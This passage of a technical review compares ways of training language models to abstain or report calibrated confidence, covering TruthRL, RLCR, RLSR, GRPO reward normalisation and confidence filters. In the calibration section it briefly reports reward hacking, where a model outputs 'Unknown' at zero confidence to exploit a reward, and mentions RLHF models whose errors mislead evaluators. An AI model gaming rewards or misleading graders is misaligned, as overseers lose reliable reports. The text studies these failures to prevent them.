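| Model and prompt | Measure | SFT | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
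|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, direct answer | Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| | AUROC | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.589 |
| | Accuracy | 0.873 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.906 |
| Mistral 7B, direct answer | Calibration error | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| | AUROC | 0.588 | 0.550 | 0.509 | 0.579 |
| | Accuracy | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | Calibration error | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.085 |
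| | AUROC | 0.624 | 0.579 | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| | Accuracy | 0.872 | 0.877 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy, but they did not reliably improve how well the model's confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. When Mistral was trained with PPO-M and answered directly, its calibration error was only 0.011 and its AUROC was barely above chance, so its stated confidence was accurate on average but almost useless for filtering out wrong answers. When Mistral reasoned before answering, both corrections also improved the ranking.

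The results also weaken Leng and colleagues' claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. With direct answers, PPO reduced Llama's calibration error on four of the six question sets. Mistral's error rose on five of the six, but by less than 0.02 each time. A biased reward model therefore does not always worsen the language model's calibration, partly because higher accuracy can offset higher stated confidence.

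Neither correction checks answers against known facts, so both can still reward the language model for confidently stating a persuasive falsehood if the reward model scores it highly.

### When training exaggerates a preference

Even an unbiased sample of human preferences can lead to overconfidence if training exaggerates them. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes poor calibration to this exaggeration, known as preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one reply to another, a collapsed model might give the preferred reply 95% of the two replies' combined probability. The paper argues that the same thing happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right.

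Fine-tuning four chat models on the correct answers to 3,000 exam questions reduced their calibration error on similar questions from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 and slightly raised their accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the error less, to 0.060–0.113. On a different set of science questions, however, temperature scaling worked at least as well as fine-tuning for two of the four models.

These results show that fine-tuning can repair calibration, but not that preference collapse caused the damage, since training on correct answers could help whatever the cause. The paper also counts Vicuna as an RLHF model, but Vicuna's developers used only SFT, so preference training cannot explain its initial error of 0.142. The tests do not include AUROC, which would show whether the repair also helped a filter rank answers.

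### Making "I don't know" worth more

One remedy is to reward abstention more. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tried this on PopQA, giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.85 and using another language model as the judge in place of human raters. When an answer key determined the reward instead, a Qwen model abstained on 38% of questions and got 16% wrong. With a lenient judge, it abstained half as often and gave twice as many wrong answers.

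A short calculation shows why. Suppose that an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected one earns 0, and the judge accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Answering then pays better than abstaining when

$$p+(1-p)f>0.85$$

With a perfect judge, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 85%. If the judge accepts half of all wrong answers, the threshold falls to 70%. If it accepts more than 85% of them, guessing is always better than abstaining. The paper concludes that a judge of this size has to be stricter for the model to learn to abstain.

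Grading instructions can also reward admitting uncertainty. A grading prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5, with 1 point for a confident, entirely wrong answer, 2 for an unconfident wrong answer and 3 for "I don't know". If a confident correct answer earns 5, a confident answer has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

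This works only if the grader can identify errors. A grader who notices one confident error in five and gives the other four full marks would give confident errors an average score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2. The model would then score higher for a confident error than for abstaining, despite the instructions. On this scale, a grader has to catch more than half of all confident errors for "I don't know" to score higher on average.

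Asking raters to check facts can make their preferences more informative, but they may still miss errors. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, people who had first checked a reply for specific errors gave overall ratings that tracked almost every type of error more closely than other people's ratings did. But the crowdworkers doing this checking still missed most of the factual errors in authoritative-sounding replies, even though their instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google.

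More reliable feedback seems to help. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This supports checking answers more carefully, but there still seems to be no direct evidence that telling human raters to prefer honest uncertainty increases warranted abstention.

Raters can probably judge whether "I don't know" is the right response more easily for unanswerable questions than for questions about obscure facts, which they would have to look up. This could help explain why DPO raised Tülu 3's recall on *AbstentionBench*.

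### From wording to the accuracy-rejection curve

A preference for confident wording changes what a model writes, but not necessarily how well its internal scores rank its answers. For example, penalising "I don't know" equally on every question leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Moon found that preference optimisation barely changed AUROC on multiple-choice questions.

Studies of raters mostly concern wording, which is all a reader sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated while its token probabilities are well calibrated, or the reverse.

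Even when a model's wording is overconfident, it can partly indicate which answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to express their certainty on exam questions. Emphatic replies were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, so withholding the hedged replies would have raised accuracy. However, these figures combine models of different ability, and some of the smaller models hedged more, so the gap within a single model may be narrower.

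Wen and colleagues come closest to testing a filter, because their evaluators decided which answers to accept. RLHF made the evaluators worse at rejecting errors, but the researchers did not test whether the model's own probabilities had also become less useful for this. One could test this by training the same SFT model on two sets of feedback that differ only in how raters treat uncertainty. Comparing the two resulting models' accuracy-rejection curves, and their error rates at equal coverage, would show whether the feedback had changed how answers rank by probability or only how they are worded.

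## Experiments that reward abstention or calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to withhold answers it would probably get wrong, if wrong answers score lower than "I don't know". In most of the experiments that support this, a program or another language model checks each answer against a known correct one. These experiments show what reinforcement learning can achieve with a reliable grader, but not how ordinary RLHF, which relies on people's preferences, affects abstention.

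### Separate scores for right, wrong and withheld answers

The simplest approach gives a correct answer 1 point, "I don't know" a points and an error −λ points. By the threshold formula given earlier, answering beats abstaining on average when the chance p of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{a+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set a to 0 and λ to 1, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They then tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions and two sets whose questions combine several facts. The prompt always told the model to write "I don't know" when uncertain. These are Llama's average results when it answered from memory, with the last column calculated from the others:

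| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT with "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| 1 point if correct, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

TruthRL removed about three fifths of the errors and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. When abstaining scored the same as an error, the model got more questions right but stopped abstaining altogether. Supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain nearly as often as TruthRL did, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before. For Qwen, TruthRL reduced errors from 61.4% to 12.9% but also reduced correct answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. These figures don't show whether a confidence filter on the original model would have done as well while answering the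 same share of questions.

SFT also made the model abstain on maths problems it could previously solve. The original Llama model got 83% of GSM8K problems right. After SFT, it abstained on 91% and got 2% right, while the TruthRL model abstained on 3% and got 85% right. This fits Schulman's argument that a model can learn when to abstain through reinforcement learning but not through imitation.

With λ at 1, raising the score for abstaining, a, from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 25% to 50% to 75%. When Wei and colleagues did this on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt, abstention rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, and accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 68% to 74% to 76%.

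Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the same score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and withheld answers:

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
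| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When abstaining scores −0.5, a blind guess among four options does as well on average, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. The difference between the models at higher abstention scores probably reflects their ability. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%, so at a threshold of 50%, Granite would lose points on average by answering everything, while Qwen would gain.

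However, Granite would have earned more reward by answering some questions when abstaining scored 0.3 than by refusing them all. When abstaining scored 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Answers that accurate earn 0.42 points on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. The test set had only about 100 questions, so this average is uncertain.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) kept the score for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty λ instead, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), or 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 10. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and abstained on 60–95% of the hard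 puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones.

On competition maths problems with a larger model, Qwen3.5 4B, a penalty of 1 reduced errors from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems. A model can check its work on a puzzle or a maths problem in a way that it can't check a remembered date, so these results are weaker evidence about uncertain facts than TruthRL's.

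Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the full range of penalties, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. An operator who wants a different abstention rate may therefore have to train another model, which a confidence filter does not require.

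Abstentions also depended partly on chance. On the logic puzzles, the model with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each question up to 64 times until the model answered, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. Repeating the questions therefore added about 15 percentage points of right answers and 4 of wrong ones. These extra answers would have earned points overall under the training reward, so the model had abstained too often.

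Rewarding a model for declining unanswerable questions can still encourage it to guess when it is unsure of a fact. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives up to 1 point for "I don't know" when a question has no answer, and most of that point depends on correctly explaining what is missing. When the question does have an answer, the model loses 1 point for "I don't know" but nothing for a wrong answer. A model that recognises a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer therefore does best to guess.

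### When the penalty for errors cancels out

A heavy penalty for errors does not teach abstention if the model never abstains during training. Most of these experiments use GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples a group of replies to each question and compares their rewards. Training then raises or lowers the probability of reply i according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

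Suppose that the model writes four replies, one correct and three wrong. With no penalty, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a penalty of 10, they are 1, −10, −10 and −10. Subtracting the mean gives 0.75 and −0.25 in the first case and 8.25 and −2.75 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 or 4.76, gives the same advantages in both cases:

| Four replies | Penalty | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
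|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 correct, 3 wrong | 0, 1 or 10 | +1.73 | −0.58 | |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | 10 | +1.09 | −1.00 | +0.90 |
| 4 wrong | any | | 0 | |
| 4 abstentions | any | | | 0 |

The penalty matters only when the group contains an abstention to compare with the errors. If all four replies are wrong, the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the kind of question on which it should abstain. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Mohamadi and colleagues use, do not divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, a penalty of 10 makes every advantage in the first row 11 times as large as without a penalty, leaving their proportions unchanged.

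Jha and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained Granite on maths problems without listed options. Although the prompt offered "I don't know", the model wrote it only 0.03% of the time. At that rate, a group of eight replies has about a 0.2% chance of containing one abstention. After reinforcement learning, the model got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

They then restored abstention by adding an SFT stage that replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version answered 35% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. It made fewer errors than the model that answered everything, but only 57% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 66% for that model. A version that learned to abstain on the questions the original model had got wrong did worse, with 39% of its answers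 right.

The opposite failure is a model that abstains on everything. If all the replies in a group are "I don't know", the advantages are again zero, so the reward doesn't push the model to start answering. In the logic puzzles, the model with a penalty of 10 saw its abstention rate on easy puzzles rise to 97% early in training, then fall back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

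A plausible explanation is that a heavy penalty makes abstaining the better choice before the model has learned which questions it can answer. At 80% accuracy and a penalty of 10, an answer earns −1.2 points on average. Whether the model recovers depends on how often it still answers. If it abstains 97% of the time, 22% of groups of eight replies contain at least one answer, but at 99.9% fewer than 1% do. A smaller penalty early in training might avoid this problem.

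A grader that rejects correct answers can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with fixed matching rules, the model abstained on 96.4% of the CRAG questions and got none right. Under their scoring, if a model is right with probability p and the grader accepts only a share g of correct answers, answering earns 2pg − 1 on average. This is never positive when g is 0.5 or below, so even a model that is always right would gain nothing on average by answering.

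### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know". Their method, RLCR, gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Luo and colleagues write the reward as

$$R = y - (s-y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

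$$p\big[1-(1-s)^2\big]-(1-p)s^2 = p^2-(s-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when s equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.49 at a stated confidence of 0.7, but 0.40 at a stated confidence of 1. When s equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

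The connection with abstention is closer than it looks. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that one can build such rewards by averaging over the threshold rules described earlier, in which a correct answer earns 1 point and an error costs t/(1 − t). Suppose that stating confidence s means answering under every rule with a threshold below s and abstaining under the rest, and that each rule has weight 2(1 − t). The totals are then

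$$\int_0^s 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-s)^2, \qquad -\int_0^s 2t\,dt = -s^2$$

for a correct and a wrong answer, which are exactly the RLCR rewards. A model that states its confidence honestly is therefore making the best choice under all of these rules at once.

The point for correctness is essential because without it, a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The average reward for honest confidence is then −p(1 − p), which is zero whether the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on the squared error alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets.

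Doubling the squared-error term causes a milder version of the same problem. A model that honestly reports confidence p then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so it does better by giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. On a version of HotpotQA (questions about several supplied texts, some of which the researchers had removed), accuracy with the doubled term was 53% on the easiest questions and 10% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% under a reward for correctness alone.

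Towards the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is also a form of abstention at a threshold of 50%. The abstention did not stay selective, and accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems fell from between 39% and 53% to almost zero. They prove that a reward avoids this problem if reporting honest confidence maximises it and a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. For a squared-error term of weight k, that requires k to be at most 1, which RLCR just meets.

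Luo and colleagues found that RLCR reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.57 to 0.05 on questions like those in training, but the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They compared models trained with RLCR, RLVR and their own method on questions that all three had got right or all three had got wrong. The RLCR model's average confidence was 0.45 when it was right and 0.39 when it was wrong.

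In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) also found that RLCR improved calibration but worsened ranking. Averaged over four question sets, the RLCR models had lower calibration error than the original Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but their AUROC was also lower, by 0.05 to 0.09. The comparison is not quite fair, because they used stated confidence for RLCR and semantic entropy over 16 samples for the original models, so part of the loss in AUROC may come from this difference rather than from the training.

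### Rewarding the order of the answers

Luo and colleagues designed a reward for ranking itself, called RLSR. They pool the replies to many questions, sort them by stated confidence, and give a correct reply $+\alpha$ points and a wrong one $-\alpha$, where

$$\alpha = \sum_{j=1}^{\rho} \frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

N is the number of replies in the pool, and ρ is the reply's rank, counted from the least confident. The weights are proportional to how much each error adds to the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), so a higher reward means a smaller area. Each pool held 1,536 replies, 32 for each of 48 questions.

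They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the version of HotpotQA with missing texts, and measured accuracy among the answers with the highest stated confidence. The last column is an average over six other sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA:

| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AURC, other sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
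| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

RLSR has the best risk-coverage curve, even though RLCR is much better calibrated. Most of RLSR's advantage over the other two trained models seems to come from ranking its answers better by confidence, because all three usually made about as many errors when they answered everything. On questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong, compared with 1.00 and 0.98 for RLVR. As Tan and colleagues point out, RLSR's reward doesn't train the model to state its true chance of being right, so an operator has to use labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold.

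A test on medical exam questions shows how few questions a model may answer under a strict error limit. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds on half of the questions, aiming for 75% accuracy, and applied them to the other half. The RLSR model answered 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%), while the RLCR model answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). These are too few answers to tell whether the methods differ.

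Yu and colleagues instead trained models to make agreement among sampled answers, and so semantic entropy, more informative. Their method, CSR, adds this term to an ordinary reward for correctness:

$$y\,q + (1-y)(1-q)$$

where q is the share of the other sampled replies with the same meaning. A correct reply earns more if the others agree with it, and a wrong one earns more if they don't.

The researchers trained on HotpotQA without supplying its accompanying texts, and tested on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a set of web search questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, average AUROC with semantic entropy rose from 0.79 to 0.87, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.50 to 0.55. Average accuracy stayed at about 33%, so the larger area must come from better ranking of answers by uncertainty. Both measures also improved for Llama and Mistral. When the researchers removed the reward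 for correctness, accuracy fell to about 3%, much as it did when Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration alone.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also use agreement between samples, but to train the model to label each answer "sure" or "unsure". The model earns a point for "sure" if at least five of ten samples share the answer's meaning, and for "unsure" if fewer do. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B answered 68.4% of the questions correctly before this training. Afterward, it answered 61.7% correctly and marked those answers "sure", compared with 26.3% answered correctly after SFT with refusals. However, a wrong answer labeled "sure" still earns the point if most of the samples repeat the error, so only a separate reward for correctness discourages such errors.

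### Preference data based on what the model knows

RLHF's own machinery can also reward abstention if the comparisons take the model's knowledge into account. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, made an early attempt at this with RLKF, or reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. They kept the reward model and PPO but added comparisons that a program generated from the model's own answers. For each arithmetic question, they sampled several replies from Llama 2 7B Chat and chose a pair as follows:

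- If every reply was correct, they preferred a correct answer to a refusal.
- If only some were correct, they preferred a correct answer to a wrong one.
- If none were correct, they preferred a refusal to a wrong answer.

For GSM8K they used no answer key, and preferred an answer to a refusal when more than half of the samples agreed. They also trained an RLHF baseline on the same prompts, with a reward model that had learned only from general comparisons of helpfulness. These are the results on new arithmetic questions:

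| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, cautious prompt | 24.1% | 31.0% | 44.9% | 43.7% |
| RLHF | 27.4% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 40.1% |
| PPO with scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 27.6% | 32.4% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% | 72.8% |

RLHF and RLKF differ here mainly in the comparisons used to train the reward model, so this result is good evidence that the content of the preference data matters. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, where 29.6% of the RLKF model's answers were right, compared with 25.0% for the original model, which answered almost every question. Llama 2 Chat had already gone through RLHF, so the baseline shows the effect of an extra round of RLHF.

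Wei and colleagues tried both methods on factual questions and found smaller effects. When Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory, RLKF raised its abstention rate from 15% to 40%, but raised the accuracy of its answers only from 38% to 42%. RLHF lowered that accuracy to 26%. Qwen's answers were 27% accurate before training, 26% after RLHF and 30% after RLKF. They don't describe the preference data for their RLHF baseline, so its poor result may not apply to other versions of RLHF.

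Wei and colleagues also used DPO, with pairs that preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer when a question seemed beyond the model. With retrieved documents in the prompt, one round reduced Llama's average error rate only from 54% to 51%. Further rounds, each with new pairs from the updated model, reduced it to 32%, but one more raised it to 43%. TruthRL reached 19%. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because a question counted as beyond the model only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. If the model got a question right even once, no pair preferred abstention on it.

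## Trained abstention compared with a confidence filter

The fairest baseline for a model trained to abstain is the same model before that training, with a confidence filter that withholds the same share of answers. If the filtered model gives as few wrong answers, the model did not need to be trained to abstain.

An early filter of this kind used a reward model from preference training. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind system that answers from Google Search results and quotes a supporting passage. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it, and chose the better of two answers. The researchers trained the reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons. GopherCite's language model always produces an answer, but the system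 shows "I don't know" instead if the reward model scores that answer below a threshold.

Raters approved of 80% of the answers to a set of Natural Questions, and of 90% of those that remained after a filter withheld the lowest-scoring 30%. For every 100 questions, the filter therefore withheld about 13 of the 20 poor answers, along with 17 good ones. On questions that call for an explanation, it raised approval from 67% to 80%. It worked better than a filter based on the language model's own probabilities.

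The reward model seems to have mattered more here than reinforcement learning did. The best system for Natural Questions used a model trained with SFT alone and picked the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 64. Approval was lower, at 75%, when a reinforcement-learning model replaced the SFT model, although on 115 questions that difference could be chance.

Raters can also approve of false answers. On TruthfulQA, they found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A filter that predicts raters' approval would let that answer through.

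### Answering better or abstaining better

Zhang and colleagues used an answer key to compare trained abstention with a confidence filter. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with TruthRL, which rewards correct answers, penalises errors and gives "I don't know" a score in between. They trained each model separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, for nine settings in total. In each setting, they adjusted the filter so that the starting model answered as many questions as the TruthRL model did.

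At equal coverage, a method can reduce errors in only two ways. It can turn wrong answers into right ones, or it can withhold more of the wrong answers. Suppose that the starting model answers N questions and gets a share $r_0$ wrong. Among the questions that the new system still answers, it fixes F wrong answers and breaks B right ones. It also withholds W questions that the starting model got wrong. The number of errors left is

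$$r_0N-(F-B)-W$$

Dividing by cN, the number of questions answered at coverage c, gives the selective risk:

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-\underbrace{\frac{F-B}{cN}}_{\text{answering}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{W}{(1-c)N}}_{\text{distinguishing}}$$

Zhang and colleagues call the two marked quantities answering ability and distinguishing ability. Distinguishing ability is the share of unanswered questions that the starting model would have got wrong. A filter doesn't change the model's answers, so its answering ability is zero.

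Take 100 questions, of which the starting model gets 60 right. A filter and a trained model each withhold 30, but the trained model also fixes six answers and breaks two:

| | Filter | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers before | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers among the 30 withheld | 24 | 24 |
| Fixed minus broken | 0 | 4 |
| Errors among the 70 answered | 16 | 12 |
| Selective risk | 22.9% | 17.1% |

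Distinguishing ability is 24/30, or 80%, for both the trained model and the filter, so the trained model's lower risk comes entirely from better answers. The filter could match that risk by selection alone only if 28 of the 30 answers it withholds were wrong.

These are the results for TruthRL and three filters, averaged over the three models. The "random" column is the starting model's error rate, which follows from the published risks and shows what withholding answers at random would achieve:

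| Share of withheld answers that were wrong | Random | Log-probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 60% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| PopQA | 74% | 74.9% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| TriviaQA | 31% | 39.3% | 62.7% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| Mean | 55% | 59.5% | 74.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

TruthRL looks far better than a log-probability filter at choosing which answers to withhold, but that filter does little better than chance. TruthRL has no such advantage over a semantic-entropy filter. Its average risk was still lower than that filter's, at 26.9% compared with 31.3%. Better answers reduced TruthRL's risk by about 5.1 percentage points, and the semantic-entropy filter's slightly better selection offset about 0.7 points of that.

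The log-probability filter was weak here probably because the models in this experiment reasoned before answering. In the Llama 2 results, the likelihood of a single answer ranked TriviaQA answers well even after RLHF. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) explains that when a model reasons first, an answer's likelihood depends heavily on that reasoning. If the reasoning has already led to the wrong city, the model will write that city's name with high probability.

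Distinguishing ability depends on the starting model's answers, so abstaining on a question the starting model got wrong counts as a good decision even if the trained model could now answer it correctly.

### Training for accuracy and then filtering

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and leave abstention to a filter. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They compared the result with TruthRL at three scores for abstaining, and with two other methods: R-Tuning, which uses SFT to teach a model to say when it is unsure, and UCPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning. The table shows average risks over the nine settings, with every filter matched to the coverage of the method in its row:

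| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, starting model | Semantic entropy, after accuracy training | Probe, after accuracy training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scores 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scores 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstaining scores −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
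| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on the untrained model. TruthRL beat that filter but did slightly worse on average than accuracy training followed by the probe.

Accuracy training lowered the filter's risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. The comparisons use the same 18 pairs of curves at five levels of coverage, so they are not independent. The probe's average lead of 1.5 points over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the probe led by 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL led by 0.3 points. The evidence is therefore strong that the simpler recipe can compete with TruthRL, but weaker that it is better.

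Grading errors probably do not explain the results. The grading model's labels matched human labels on 91% of 300 answers. It wrongly rejected 25 answers and wrongly accepted one, and these errors occurred at similar rates before and after each kind of training.

### Why refitting a probe helps

As noted earlier, the area under the risk-coverage curve improved in 28 of 36 cases after accuracy training, often despite worse ranking. Under the approximation used earlier for the Llama 2 curves, a five-point gain in accuracy roughly makes up for a ranking loss of 0.05 in AUROC. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is about 0.815 when accuracy is 60% and AUROC is 0.85, and about 0.818 when accuracy is 65% and AUROC is 0.80.

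The damage was worst in Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it depended on the choice of score. When the model answered 74% of the TriviaQA questions, accuracy training raised the risk from 7.1% to 9.7% with semantic entropy but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.0% with the probe.

The probe is a logistic regression on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at the last token of its reply. Zhang and colleagues fitted the probe on the model's own graded answers to training questions, then refitted it after accuracy training. Refitting is not an option for semantic entropy when the sampled answers stop varying.

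The hidden state can still carry information that the samples have lost. Training may shrink the signal or move it to other numbers in the hidden state. The researchers rescale each number to a standard range and then refit the probe, so it can still detect a signal that has shrunk or moved. Refitting cannot restore information that training has removed, so the probe's stable AUROC suggests that much of the information survived.

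*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) finds that base models and their post-trained versions represent truthfulness along very similar directions in their hidden states, and that a direction found in the base model also works for changing the post-trained model's behaviour. It is therefore plausible that a probe would also keep working after RLHF, but this result does not show how well a probe would rank a chat model's uncertain answers.

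### Control over coverage

Zhang and colleagues retrained the TruthRL models with three different scores for abstaining, ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. In eight of the nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 points across the three scores, although raising the score should have made the models far more cautious. Wei and colleagues had found a clearer effect of changing this score on CRAG.

In a wider test on Qwen2.5 7B, coverage was nearly complete when abstaining scored −1, the same as an error. It dropped abruptly at −0.9 and then changed little up to 0. The way GRPO normalises rewards may explain this. Suppose five replies to one question include three errors and two abstentions. If abstaining scores −1, all five rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If it scores −0.9, each abstention gets an advantage of 1.22 and each error −0.82. These advantages are the same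 at a score of 0 or 0.5, just as the size of the error penalty cancelled out in the earlier example. The exact score matters only when a group contains correct answers, errors and abstentions.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, identify a further problem. Suppose a model answers with probability σ(v), and answering earns m points more on average than abstaining. Training then changes v in proportion to

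$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value and β again sets the drift penalty. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets little push from the reward and little pull from the penalty, which ought to bring it back.

The model also abstains on questions it should answer, because it does not learn a separate v for each question. Losses on hard questions make it less likely to answer easy ones too. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. The TruthRL models of Zhang and colleagues abstained less, answering between 19% and 92% of the questions.

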